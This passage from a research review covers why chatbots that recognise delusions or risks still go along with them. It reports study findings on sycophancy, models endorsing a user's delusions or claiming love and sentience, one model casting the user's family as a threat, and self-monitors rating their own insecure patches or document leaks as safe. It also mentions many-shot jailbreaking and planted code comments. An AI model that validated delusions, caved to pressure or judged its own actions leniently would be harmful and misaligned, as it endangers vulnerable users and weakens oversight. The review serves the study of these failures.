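| Model | Prompts flagged | Safe answers | Gap | Prompts flagged but answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 45.0% | +50.2 | 50.2% to 55.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.8% | 56.2% | +19.6 | 19.6% to 43.8% |
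| Grok 4.1 | 42.2% | 39.2% | +3.0 | 3.0% to 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 80.2% | 87.4% | −7.2 | 0% to 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 89.8% | −10.2 | 0% to 10.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.4% | 22.6% | −14.2 | 0% to 8.4% |

The last column gives the share of prompts that a model recognised as unsafe and still mishandled, which is what most people would want from a measure of the gap. The average rates of recognition and safe answering can only set limits on this share. If a model flags 80 out of 100 prompts and answers 60 safely, it has given 40 unsafe answers. Only 20 prompts went unflagged, so between 20 and 40 of the unsafe answers went to flagged prompts. The formula gives 20, the lowest possible number.

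Grok 4.1's three-point gap between the two averages doesn't show whether it acted on the problems it recognised. The gap would be harmless if Grok gave safe answers to almost all the prompts it flagged and unsafe answers to nearly all the others. But the averages could be the same if it mishandled every prompt it flagged. Only a prompt-by-prompt comparison could distinguish these cases.

What the formula really measures is a difference between two groups:

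Δ = (flagged, answered unsafely) − (not flagged, answered safely)

A negative gap means that the second group is larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe answers to at least 10.2% of the prompts without flagging them as unsafe. A model can reasonably classify a question about a ceiling light as acceptable and then, when answering, advise the person to wait for daylight and a helper. The Claude models' low share of unsafe answers is good evidence that they handled these prompts well. Their negative gap adds little to that evidence, because GPT-4.1 mini has an even more negative gap and answered 77% of the prompts unsafely. Its gap is negative because it flagged hardly any prompts.

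The large positive gaps should also be discounted somewhat. Gemini flagged 95.2% of the prompts as unsafe, but every prompt was unsafe, so the test couldn't measure its false positive rate. The standard for a safe answer was strict too. An answer had to meet two requirements, and most of the 55% of Gemini's answers that counted as unsafe failed only one. For example, an answer that suggested a safer method but didn't mention the risk of falling at the user's age would count as unsafe. Even so, at least half of the prompts were ones that Gemini flagged as unsafe in one test but answered inadequately in the other.

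### The gap differs between subjects

Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, made the case-by-case comparison that the formula leaves out, though for openly harmful requests. Bugaud gave five open models each scenario in two forms, one asking them to identify the harm and one asking for help in committing it. The model both identified the harm and gave substantial guidance in 4% of model-scenario pairs about human trafficking, 53% of those about scientific fraud and 79% of those about surveillance.

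A model's gap on one subject is therefore a poor guide to its gap on another. Bugaud noticed afterwards that the gap was smallest for harms covered by specific criminal laws with agencies to enforce them, but could not establish why. Agreeing with a man's theory of the tides breaks no law and looks nothing like answering a harmful request. If models have learned to be cautious mainly about recognised crimes, conversational harm would be among the subjects where they are least likely to act, but no one has tested this.

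### Nothing in an ordinary turn asks the question

The simplest explanation of the gap is that an ordinary message doesn't require the model to assess the conversation. In his sixth message Tomas asks for a letter, and a model trained to be helpful writes one. If someone asked, it might give a worrying account of his lost sleep and his job, but it can write the letter without doing so.

The matched conversations support part of this explanation. OLMo-3-7B suggested help in 42% of its final replies to users who were distressed but not deluded, so it could give a suitable reply. It usually did not suggest help to deluded users. The researchers attribute this to a lack of trigger salience, meaning that the models could give the right response but did not treat the delusion as a signal to give it.

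Fan and colleagues had a separate model analyse each prompt, name the risk to an older person, and write instructions for the chatbot to follow in its answer. The share of safe answers rose from 45.0% to 88.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 56.2% to 91.7% for GPT-5.1. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge but needed something to activate it.

The paper's result for GPT-4.1 mini complicates this conclusion. The model improved more than Gemini and GPT-5.1 did, from 22.6% to 72.0%, although it had flagged only 8.4% of the prompts when asked. The instructions can't have activated an awareness that the model showed so little sign of having. They probably supplied the judgement it lacked, and they may have partly done so for Gemini and GPT-5.1. The improvement shows that models can follow good advice about a risk, but not that asking about the risk without giving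 advice would have been enough.

*Lost in Delusion* tests this more directly by having the open models assess the user's distress before replying. Their replies then enabled less harm in the control conversations but not in the delusional ones. The models nearly always identified the distress but still wrote replies that went along with the harm, so not being asked about distress is only part of the explanation.

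### Premises that nobody has challenged

The same researchers propose that each time the chatbot goes along with a delusional claim, the claim becomes a shared assumption, and a later objection would contradict more of what the chatbot has already said. They call this "narrative debt". In Tomas's conversation, the debt would begin with the third reply, which calls the matches striking. By the sixth turn, a chatbot that refused to write the letter would have to take back most of what it had said.

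The evidence for narrative debt comes from unbroken runs of replies in which a model accepted the user's premises. Longer runs were associated with fewer interventions in the delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44) but slightly more in the controls (+0.26). Runs of replies that validated the user's feelings were associated with fewer interventions in both versions, so emotional validation alone doesn't explain why the delusional conversations went worse.

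The change of sign makes sense. When someone says that they can't sleep and no longer see the point of anything, a chatbot that accepts their account has good reason to suggest help, but accepting a claim that the sleeplessness is a divine summons makes help seem unnecessary. Many replies also failed to separate comfort from agreement. In delusional conversations, 73% to 81% of the open models' emotionally validating replies also enabled harm or went along with the delusion, compared with 28% to 38% in the controls.

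But these correlations don't show that acceptance builds up and then prevents intervention. A model that tends to accept everything and rarely suggests help would produce the same pattern even if each reply were independent of the ones before it. The three escalation schedules made no detectable difference to the outcome, but they are a weak test because the delusional part of the conversation lasted either eight or ten turns before the crisis began. The researchers present narrative debt as a hypothesis.

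An experiment could test whether the chatbot's own earlier agreement contributes to the problem by keeping the user's messages fixed and changing only the chatbot's earlier replies. One version of Tomas's transcript would keep the third reply as it is. In the other, the chatbot would use that reply to explain that chance alone would produce about eight matches. Both versions would then continue with the same messages from Tomas, and the chatbot would have to answer his request for the letter. If it questioned the theory more often in the second version, its earlier agreement would be part of the cause. The researchers recommend a similar method, replaying identical histories, for comparing possible remedies.

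### Training for warmth and agreement

A third explanation is that the gap comes from training. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, on a large collection of documents. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example conversations, and in preference optimisation it learns to produce answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. If people prefer warm and agreeable answers, the second step could teach the model to agree even when it shouldn't.

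In *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warmer also made them validate more incorrect beliefs, according to the summary in *Lost in Delusion*. Because the study changed warmth through training, it is better evidence that warmth causes this than a comparison between models that happen to differ in tone. However, it concerns factually wrong beliefs, and someone in the middle of a delusional spiral may need a different kind of challenge.

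Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the stage at which deference appears. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. For each question they measured how strongly the model preferred its own answer to a suggested wrong one, and how far the suggestion moved it:

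lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong answer, C, 10%. The right answer's lead is log 8, or about 2.1. The user then writes "I think the answer is C", and the probabilities become 50% and 40%. The lead is now about 0.2, so the user's suggestion pushed it down by about 1.9. The model still gives the right answer, but it has lost most of its lead. The same push would have changed the answer of a model that started at 60% and 20%, because its lead was only 1.1.

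This calculation separates two reasons a model may not give in. It may give little weight to what the user says, or it may give it as much weight as another model does but start with a larger lead. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the leads two to twenty times larger. The post-trained models often changed their answers less than the base models did, but in several model families the user's claim moved them further than it moved the base models.

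They identified two kinds of deference with different origins. The first is deference to a claim that appears in the same message as the question. Every base model already showed this kind, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The finished models kept the same order in 196 of 200 such comparisons. Base models haven't been trained to please users, so such training can't account for this kind of deference.

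The second is giving up an answer when the user objects in the next message. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. They gave in even more often if the user named an alternative, and in three of the families they then abandoned nearly all of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this behaviour compliance because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence should need more evidence to abandon an answer it holds firmly.

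Preference optimisation does not always cause this compliance. In the Tülu 3 family, the model was most compliant after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, compliance grew at every training stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, was therefore enough to introduce the behaviour.

This second kind of deference resembles the gap between recognition and action on a very small scale. The model answers correctly when given only the question, then abandons that answer because the user disagrees. But the experiment measures only a single-letter answer after two turns, from models that do not reason first, and the answer has no consequences. It shows how a habit of agreeing with users can arise in training, but it does not show that this habit stops a model from suggesting help to a deluded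 user.

Training might also explain why the commercial models did well in the matched conversations. The researchers suggest, without direct evidence, that the models' developers may have used training examples that reward comforting a person while refusing to endorse a false belief. If this is right, the gap comes from particular training methods, and better ones can remove it.

### Information that is present but unused

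A model's internal activations may contain information that its text doesn't reflect. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this with 400 short medical cases and patient messages, 144 of them containing a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. They prompted Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to decide how urgent each case was. Its answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). A probe trained on the model's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%.

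Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. Subtracting the two numbers isn't meaningful, because AUROC covers all possible thresholds, while 45.1% is the sensitivity at the single threshold implied by the model's answers. The 45.1% figure is also too low, because the researchers' program counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained certain keywords. It often missed advice in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. A better program raised the detection rate to 72.9%.

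The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real messages would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe scored higher, so it must have detected more than the source, but some of its success could come from differences in style. Because a probe learns from human labels which differences matter, it can show that the activations contain the information needed to find hazards, but not that the model itself draws the distinction.

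Basu and colleagues then tried to make the model use the information by changing its activations as it wrote. The most successful method shifted the activations in the direction that distinguished hazards the model had caught from those it had missed. At the strongest setting, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid four of the 65 correct detections. Adjusting 20 internal features associated with hazards changed nothing. Information that a probe can read may therefore have little influence on the text the model writes.

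Unlike in the other experiments, the model in this one was asked to assess each case, and it still missed hazards. This is a failure of prompted recognition, so it can't show why a model that passes a direct test fails in conversation. It does suggest that a model may contain the relevant information internally even when the assessment in its text is missing or wrong. A monitor that reads activations could find problems that neither the reply nor a self-check mentions.

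### A rival account: the user's words as evidence

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers an explanation of why a model accepts a user's false claim. All language models revise their answers in light of the text they receive, and they would be useless if they didn't. On this account, sycophancy happens when a model gives the user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence. The explanations so far tend to assume that the model reaches a sound judgement and then fails to use it, but on this view the user's claim has changed the judgement, so the model has no separate sound judgement to act on.

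Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on factual questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied the source of the claim. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer. Pure sycophancy towards the user would have produced the opposite result.

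In another test, the researchers told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how often the model adopted the user's mistake. The test is weaker than it looks, because in both versions the researchers also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. This could have removed the reason to please the user even when the user would read the answer.

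Experiments on the weights of two small open models support the same account. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal made a model less likely to adopt the user's errors but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Its general abilities barely changed. A separate search for the weights behind accepting such corrections found about a third of the same 1,000. Among the larger models, too, those that resisted the user more were less open to credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. A chatbot that has learned to discount what Tomas says about harmonics might also discount his corrections about something he does know.

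This account fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already defer to claims in a prompt. It fits their second finding less well, since a model that drops its most confident answers as readily as its least confident ones isn't weighing evidence. Each account may explain different behaviour. In pretraining, models seem to develop a general tendency to believe what they read, and post-training can add a habit of giving way in conversation. How much each contributes in the largest current models is unknown, because Yao and colleagues studied only open models and Shapira and colleagues could not examine earlier versions of the commercial ones.

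The updating account could explain much of the gap in a delusional conversation. A model answering Tomas treats his messages as information about the world, but when asked to look for delusions in the transcript, it treats them as claims to be checked. Its answers can therefore differ even if it doesn't withhold anything it has recognised. That would also explain why asking about distress failed to help the open models with deluded users, since asking how a user feels doesn't call the user's premises into question.

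None of these experiments included a delusional conversation, though, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise or emotional validation. Their account applies best to Tomas's claim that earthquakes obey musical ratios, and much less to the reply in which the chatbot sided with him against his sister.

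## What changes as a conversation grows longer

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grows longer, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the safeguards. The post appeared in the same month as a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did.

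OpenAI was describing the models it had in 2025. Researchers have since found that a long conversation history makes some models less safe and others more cautious.

In the Stanford chat logs, Moore and colleagues found that chatbots declared romantic interest and claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations. It isn't possible to tell from real conversations whether length makes such messages more likely or the messages keep people talking. To separate the two, an experimenter has to fix the text of a conversation and vary how much of it the model receives.

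### One history, five models

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, did this with a conversation that one of them had held with ChatGPT in September 2025. The researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. The conversation ran to 116 turns and about 30,000 tokens (some 22,000 words). By turn 50, Lee and the chatbot were using the simulation to explain odd things he had seen. By the end, Lee believed he had an administrator's power to edit reality. The chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping him keep a log of evidence.

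The team gave five models this transcript, labelled as their own earlier conversation, and added one of 16 new messages from Lee, each testing for a different failure. In one, Lee wants to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he plans to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Each model answered 12 of the messages once with no history, once with the first 50 turns, and once with all 116. The models answered the other four only with the full history, because those messages made no sense without it.

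Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on ten behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score averages four of them: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee on how to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI. The safety score averages questioning the delusion, showing concern, suggesting outside help, and calming the conversation down. The other two behaviours, praise for the user and warmth, count towards neither. In the table, a dash marks a value that the paper shows only in a chart.

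| Model | Risk with 0 / 50 / 116 turns | Average risk | Safety with 0 / 50 / 116 turns | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 / 1.50 / 2.12 | 1.51 | 0.71 / 0.31 / 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.90 / – / 2.08 | 1.60 | – | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.65 / – / – | 1.91 | – | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 0.26 | 1.96 / 2.79 / 2.47 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.33 / 0.04 / – | 0.12 | 1.71 / 2.71 / – | 2.35 |

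The conversation history made GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro clearly riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast also became riskier, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), partly because Grok was already very risky without any history. When Lee said in his first message that he wanted distance from his family, Grok told him to block their texts and change his phone number. The safety scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, however, rose significantly once they had the history.

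GPT-5.2's replies suggest that it became more cautious because the longer transcript contained evidence missing from a single message. With no history, it treated Lee's claim to have "root access" to reality as a metaphor and offered to help him turn it into a creative manifesto. That is a reasonable reading of one strange message from a stranger. With 50 turns of history, it refused to design experiments to test the simulation and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. With all 116, it quoted an earlier message in which he had called the chatbot the only part of reality he was still certain of, and described this as a red flag for over-reliance.

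In one of his last messages, Lee asked for a letter that would explain the simulation to his family, which closely resembles Tomas's request to the chatbot. GPT-5.2 declined and drafted a different letter, in which Lee tells his family that he has been frightened and can't carry this alone. Gemini also declined, but because his family would see a breakdown and might have him medicated, which "would threaten us". Both models would have received the same score on a test that only counted refusals.

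Gemini could describe the problem when asked a different question. Another message told each model that the whole conversation had been a safety test about delusions and asked it to assess its own performance. Gemini answered that it had "actively participated in, reinforced, and systematized the delusions". Gemini was answering a leading question, since the message had named the problem, but its answer shows the recognition-action gap at the end of a long conversation. GPT-4o received the same message and defended its conduct.

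The history also affected Claude's replies. Given all 116 turns, Claude argued against Lee's plan to recruit followers but also told him that "the ledger is real", referring to their log of evidence. In another reply, it directed him to other people for help but again called itself Anima. Its safety score was slightly lower with the full history than with half of it, but the difference could be due to chance.

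The experiment used only one invented user, and each model answered each message once at each length. Nicholls and colleagues generated five more replies in two cases and found them largely consistent; four of the five from Grok encouraged Lee's veiled talk of suicide. One person scored most of the replies, though agreement was high on those that three people scored. The comparison with no history is also slightly artificial, because several messages mention earlier conversations that the model had not received.

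### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with real users instead of an invented one. The team took 677 stretches of conversation, 589 of them distinct, from 18 people in the Stanford chat logs. They chose each stretch, of up to 20 messages, because it contained one of 16 chatbot behaviours. Most of these behaviours are harmful, such as endorsing a delusion, and two are protective, such as discouraging self-harm.

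In this method, called replay, the model being tested replies to the user's first message. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, scores the reply, and the software then discards it. For the second test, the model receives the first message, the original chatbot's reply and the user's next message. The tests continue this way to the end of the stretch.

If the team replayed Tomas's conversation, a new model might reply at the third turn that chance would produce nearly as many matches. But at the fourth turn it would still receive the original reply, which called the matches striking, presented as its own, followed by a message from Tomas, who had hardly slept.

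Replay gives every model the same conversation, so differences between their replies come from the models themselves. It also uses the words of people who were really in trouble, which a simulated user can only imitate. But replay can't show where a model would have taken the conversation. A chatbot that would have stopped Tomas's theory at the third turn still has to reply at the sixth, and one that would have led a different person from a harmless beginning into a delusion goes undetected. Replay also can't show how the user would have reacted to a better answer.

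A rerun of GPT-4o on the same stretches is a fairer baseline for the other models than the original transcripts. Every model did better on the harmful behaviours than the chatbots in the transcripts, but most of those original replies came from GPT-4o, which also did far better when rerun. Its rate across the four behaviours that the team groups as delusional was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the transcripts. The team had picked stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better, much as students chosen for their worst exam result tend to improve on the resit. The rerun also lacked the system prompts and memories that users had in the original product.

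The table shows three of the behaviours for some of the models. Each figure is a share of the replies in the stretches of conversation chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Declares romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2% | 14.3% | 69.1% |
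| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better. OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then improved greatly by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Mini did slightly better than the full GPT-5.4 on the harmful behaviours, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 declared romantic interest a third as often as the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model from its developer in the test, seldom endorsed a delusion but almost never discouraged self-harm, so a model that rarely gives harmful replies may still fail to help.

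Hidden reasoning made little difference. When the team set GPT-5.4 to reason at length before answering, its delusional behaviours fell by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Reasoning can fail by giving a model a justification for staying in character. The larger Qwen model's hidden text often classed the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case the hidden text included a note that the model should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but the model then wrote a love letter as a being of pure love.

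The absolute rates are less trustworthy than the comparisons. The judge, GPT-5.1, uses the same definitions as the annotator in the chat-log study. That annotator raised many false alarms, and the judge's agreement with people was slightly lower than the annotator's. GPT-5.1 also comes from the company whose newest models scored best, which is a good reason to add a second judge.

### Adding hundreds of earlier messages

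To test the effect of length, the team put up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch, using only GPT-5.4. In conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% with no extra messages to 41.1% with 350.

Longer conversations contain more bad replies, and a model might simply copy those. To allow for this, Moore and colleagues fitted an equation with two causes:

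P(behaviour) = a + b × (added messages / 100) + c × (share of earlier replies with the same behaviour / 0.1)

Here b is the change per 100 added messages when the share of similar earlier replies stays the same, and c is the change per ten percentage points of that share. For every 100 added messages, behaviours that suggest a personal relationship rose by about six percentage points and delusional behaviours by about four, while discouraging harm fell by about four. Sycophancy and facilitating harm showed no clear change.

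So copying identical behaviour can't account for the whole effect. But the equation doesn't allow for what the users wrote in the added messages, or for other kinds of agreement by the chatbot, so "narrative debt" could still contribute. The comparison between 30.0% and 41.1% is also weakened because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the second figure comes from a different mix of people and subjects.

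### The chatbot people use and the model researchers test

Both experiments used an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to a model. The public mostly uses an app or website, where the company may add instructions, filters and other layers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how much this difference matters.

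The model Kimi K2 played a user in 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 about conspiracies, grandiose ideas and pseudoscience. Research assistants at Princeton copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand, pasted the answers back, and graded them. The team ran the same 14 openings with both chat models, once in ChatGPT and once through the API versions that OpenAI provides for testing them.

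GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in ChatGPT than through the API, but the difference was smaller. An API test can therefore make a product look more or less dangerous than it is, and no fixed correction would work for both models.

The audit found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT suggested outside help about equally often over the whole conversation, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, the decline OpenAI had described in August 2025. GPT-5 made few suggestions at first and more as the conversation went on. An average over 20 turns would hide this difference, which matters because the user is likely to need help more at the end than at the start.

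In ChatGPT, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and flattered the user more often than it disagreed. These figures are rough because the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours) and each condition had only 14 conversations.

The results can also go out of date, because companies can change the model behind a name without announcing it. In August 2025 an automated benchmark, Spiral-Bench, recorded about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour from the API version of GPT-5 on these openings. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same test in October, the ratio had reversed.

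### What the companies report

OpenAI has since made long conversations a target of its safety work. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes updates to help ChatGPT recognise when risk emerges over time from subtle or changing cues. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

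A percentage improvement is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise in safe responses from 50% to 76% is an improvement of 52%, but so is a rise from 25% to 38%, which would leave most responses unsafe. The update also involves "safety summaries", which scored 4.34 out of 5 for both relevance and factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Those scores measure the quality of the summaries, and a chatbot can still reply badly when the summary is good.

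Nicholls and colleagues, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, tracked how often it encouraged delusions and reported a marked improvement over the previous generation. Their own results fit that claim, since Claude resisted Lee's delusion in most of its replies. None of the three academic studies described here tested GPT-5.5 Instant, so OpenAI's figures for that model have no such support. The studies are independent to different degrees. *DelusionEval* received money from an OpenAI grant programme and support from Google, though its results are unflattering to several models from both companies.

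### Evidence and pressure

Two of the results appear to conflict. A long history made GPT-5.2 more cautious with Lee, but adding earlier messages made its successor, GPT-5.4, less protective of real users. GPT-5.4 may have regressed, but the starting points also differed. GPT-5.2 began with a single odd message, so the first 50 turns added a great deal of information about Lee's condition. GPT-5.4 began with up to 19 messages from a conversation that was already going wrong. Hundreds of older messages may have added little evidence of a problem and much more text in which the chatbot acted as an agreeable companion.

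On this reading, a growing transcript provides more evidence of a pattern but also pushes the model to continue it, because language models adapt to the examples in their input. Attackers exploit this property in many-shot jailbreaking, where they fill the input with examples of a forbidden behaviour until the model produces it too. A transcript full of affirmations may have a similar effect in a delusional spiral, even though the user isn't trying to defeat any safeguard.

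By his sixth message, Tomas's transcript contains the lost sleep, the sister's doubts and the resignation. It also contains five replies in which the chatbot never questioned his numbers. A model could treat what Tomas has said as evidence and refuse to write the letter, or it could follow the example of the earlier replies and write it. In Lee's conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly followed the earlier replies, while Claude and GPT-5.2 mostly used the evidence. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that training gave the safer models a character that depends less on the conversation, but they could not test this without access to the training.

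The cause may be the content of the conversation rather than its length. Lee's delusion deepened as his transcript grew, so the full history was more extreme as well as longer. An experimenter could separate the effects of content and length by putting 116 turns of harmless conversation, about recipes or tax returns, before the same messages. If GPT-4o then stayed as cautious as it was with no history, the content would be the cause.

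A test that uses only opening messages will miss much of the difference between models. With no history, GPT-4o's risk score was 0.44 points higher than GPT-5.2's on the three-point scale. After 50 turns with Lee, it was 1.46 points higher.

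## What happens when a chatbot judges its own conversation

When Nicholls and colleagues told their five models that the conversation with Lee had been a safety test, Gemini 3 Pro admitted that it had built up his delusions, and GPT-4o defended its conduct. Both answered inside the conversation, with the earlier turns labelled as their own. The researchers could also have asked in a fresh context, a new session in which a model reads the conversation as material to assess. The same model can judge the same transcript differently in these two settings.

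### One question in two places

Suppose the software behind Tomas's chatbot asks the model, after its sixth reply, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the conversation is to harm the user. The software can add this question to the end of the conversation, so that the model receives Tomas's six messages, its own six replies labelled "assistant", and the question. Or it can open a new session and paste all twelve messages into a single user message, with the question underneath. The words are the same in both cases, but in the second the model's replies are part of a document given to it for review.

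Two invented answers show how the verdicts might differ. Inside the conversation, the model gives a 2 and explains that it encouraged a keen amateur but told him it knew of no published work on his idea. In the new session it gives an 8, because the chatbot never checked whether chance could explain the matches and the user has since lost sleep and given up his job. Everything in the first answer is true, but it reads like a defence of the chatbot's replies.

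The software could also ask the model to write Tomas's letter and put a rating beneath it in the same response. Or Tomas could ask the model whether he is fooling himself. Unlike the software, he has a stake in the answer, and a model that tends to agree with users may treat his question as a request for reassurance.

### Self-attribution bias

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated a piece of work in a new session, in the turn after the one that contained it, and in the same turn. The models tended to rate the same work as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn, although not every model did so in every setting.

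The clearest measurement comes from code review. A model wrote patches for real software bugs and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the software projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that many of the patches would be faulty. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new session, its scores separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99, which means it ranked about 1% of pairs of working and faulty patches wrongly. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and to 0.89, or about 11% of pairs ranked wrongly, when it wrote the patch and the rating together.

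The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its scores mainly for the faulty patches among its own. General leniency can't explain the fall. If GPT-5 had added two points to the score of every patch it wrote, the order of the patches would have stayed the same, and so would the AUROC. A company could correct for that kind of leniency by moving its threshold, but moving the threshold can't correct for scores raised mainly on faulty patches.

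The bias also affected judgements about safety. In one test, the researchers hid comments in the code to prompt the model to write insecure patches, and kept only the patches that were insecure. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared in the model's own turn. In another test, a model working as an email assistant could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Equally large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

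Telling a model in a new session who had written an insecure patch made little difference to its ratings. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model, or no author. So the bias seems to depend on the layout of the conversation and not on the claim of authorship, and a company that uses a fresh context would not need to conceal where the transcript came from. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated the security of code did not consistently change the bias either.

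Who actually wrote the work did matter. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, presented as its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A self-check could therefore do well when a developer tests it on stored examples from another model, but much worse on the chatbot's own replies. Gemini's admission in Lee's conversation has the same weakness as evidence. The transcript came from ChatGPT, so Gemini was judging another model's replies presented as its own, and it might be less likely to acknowledge a delusion that it had actually helped to build.

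Most of these tests concerned code and the use of software tools. Two others are closer to conversation, and their results differ. In one, models wrote short stories based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, then rated how harmful the stories were. They tended to be most lenient towards their own. In the other, models rated essays that were presented as their own but that they had not written. According to the paper's text, models mostly favoured the essays attributed to them, but in its ranking, seven of the ten rated those essays as more harmful on average, by up to 2.4 points.

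Khullar and colleagues did not test conversations with many turns, so applying their result to a delusional spiral is an inference. The bias could be stronger there because the chatbot has made the same mistake in several replies, or weaker because the user's messages contain signs of harm that a faulty patch doesn't have. A model in a new session can at least assess such conversations. In the feasibility study *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), separate passes of Claude Opus 4.1 read emotional dialogues turn by turn and judged whether the user had formed a parasocial (one-sided) attachment to the chatbot.

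### Mistakes that go uncorrected in a model's own turn

All the models above had been asked for a rating. An earlier experiment looked at whether models correct a mistake in their own text when nobody asks them to. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error in one of two positions. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replied to it. In the other, the wrong answer was already at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The self-correction blind spot is then

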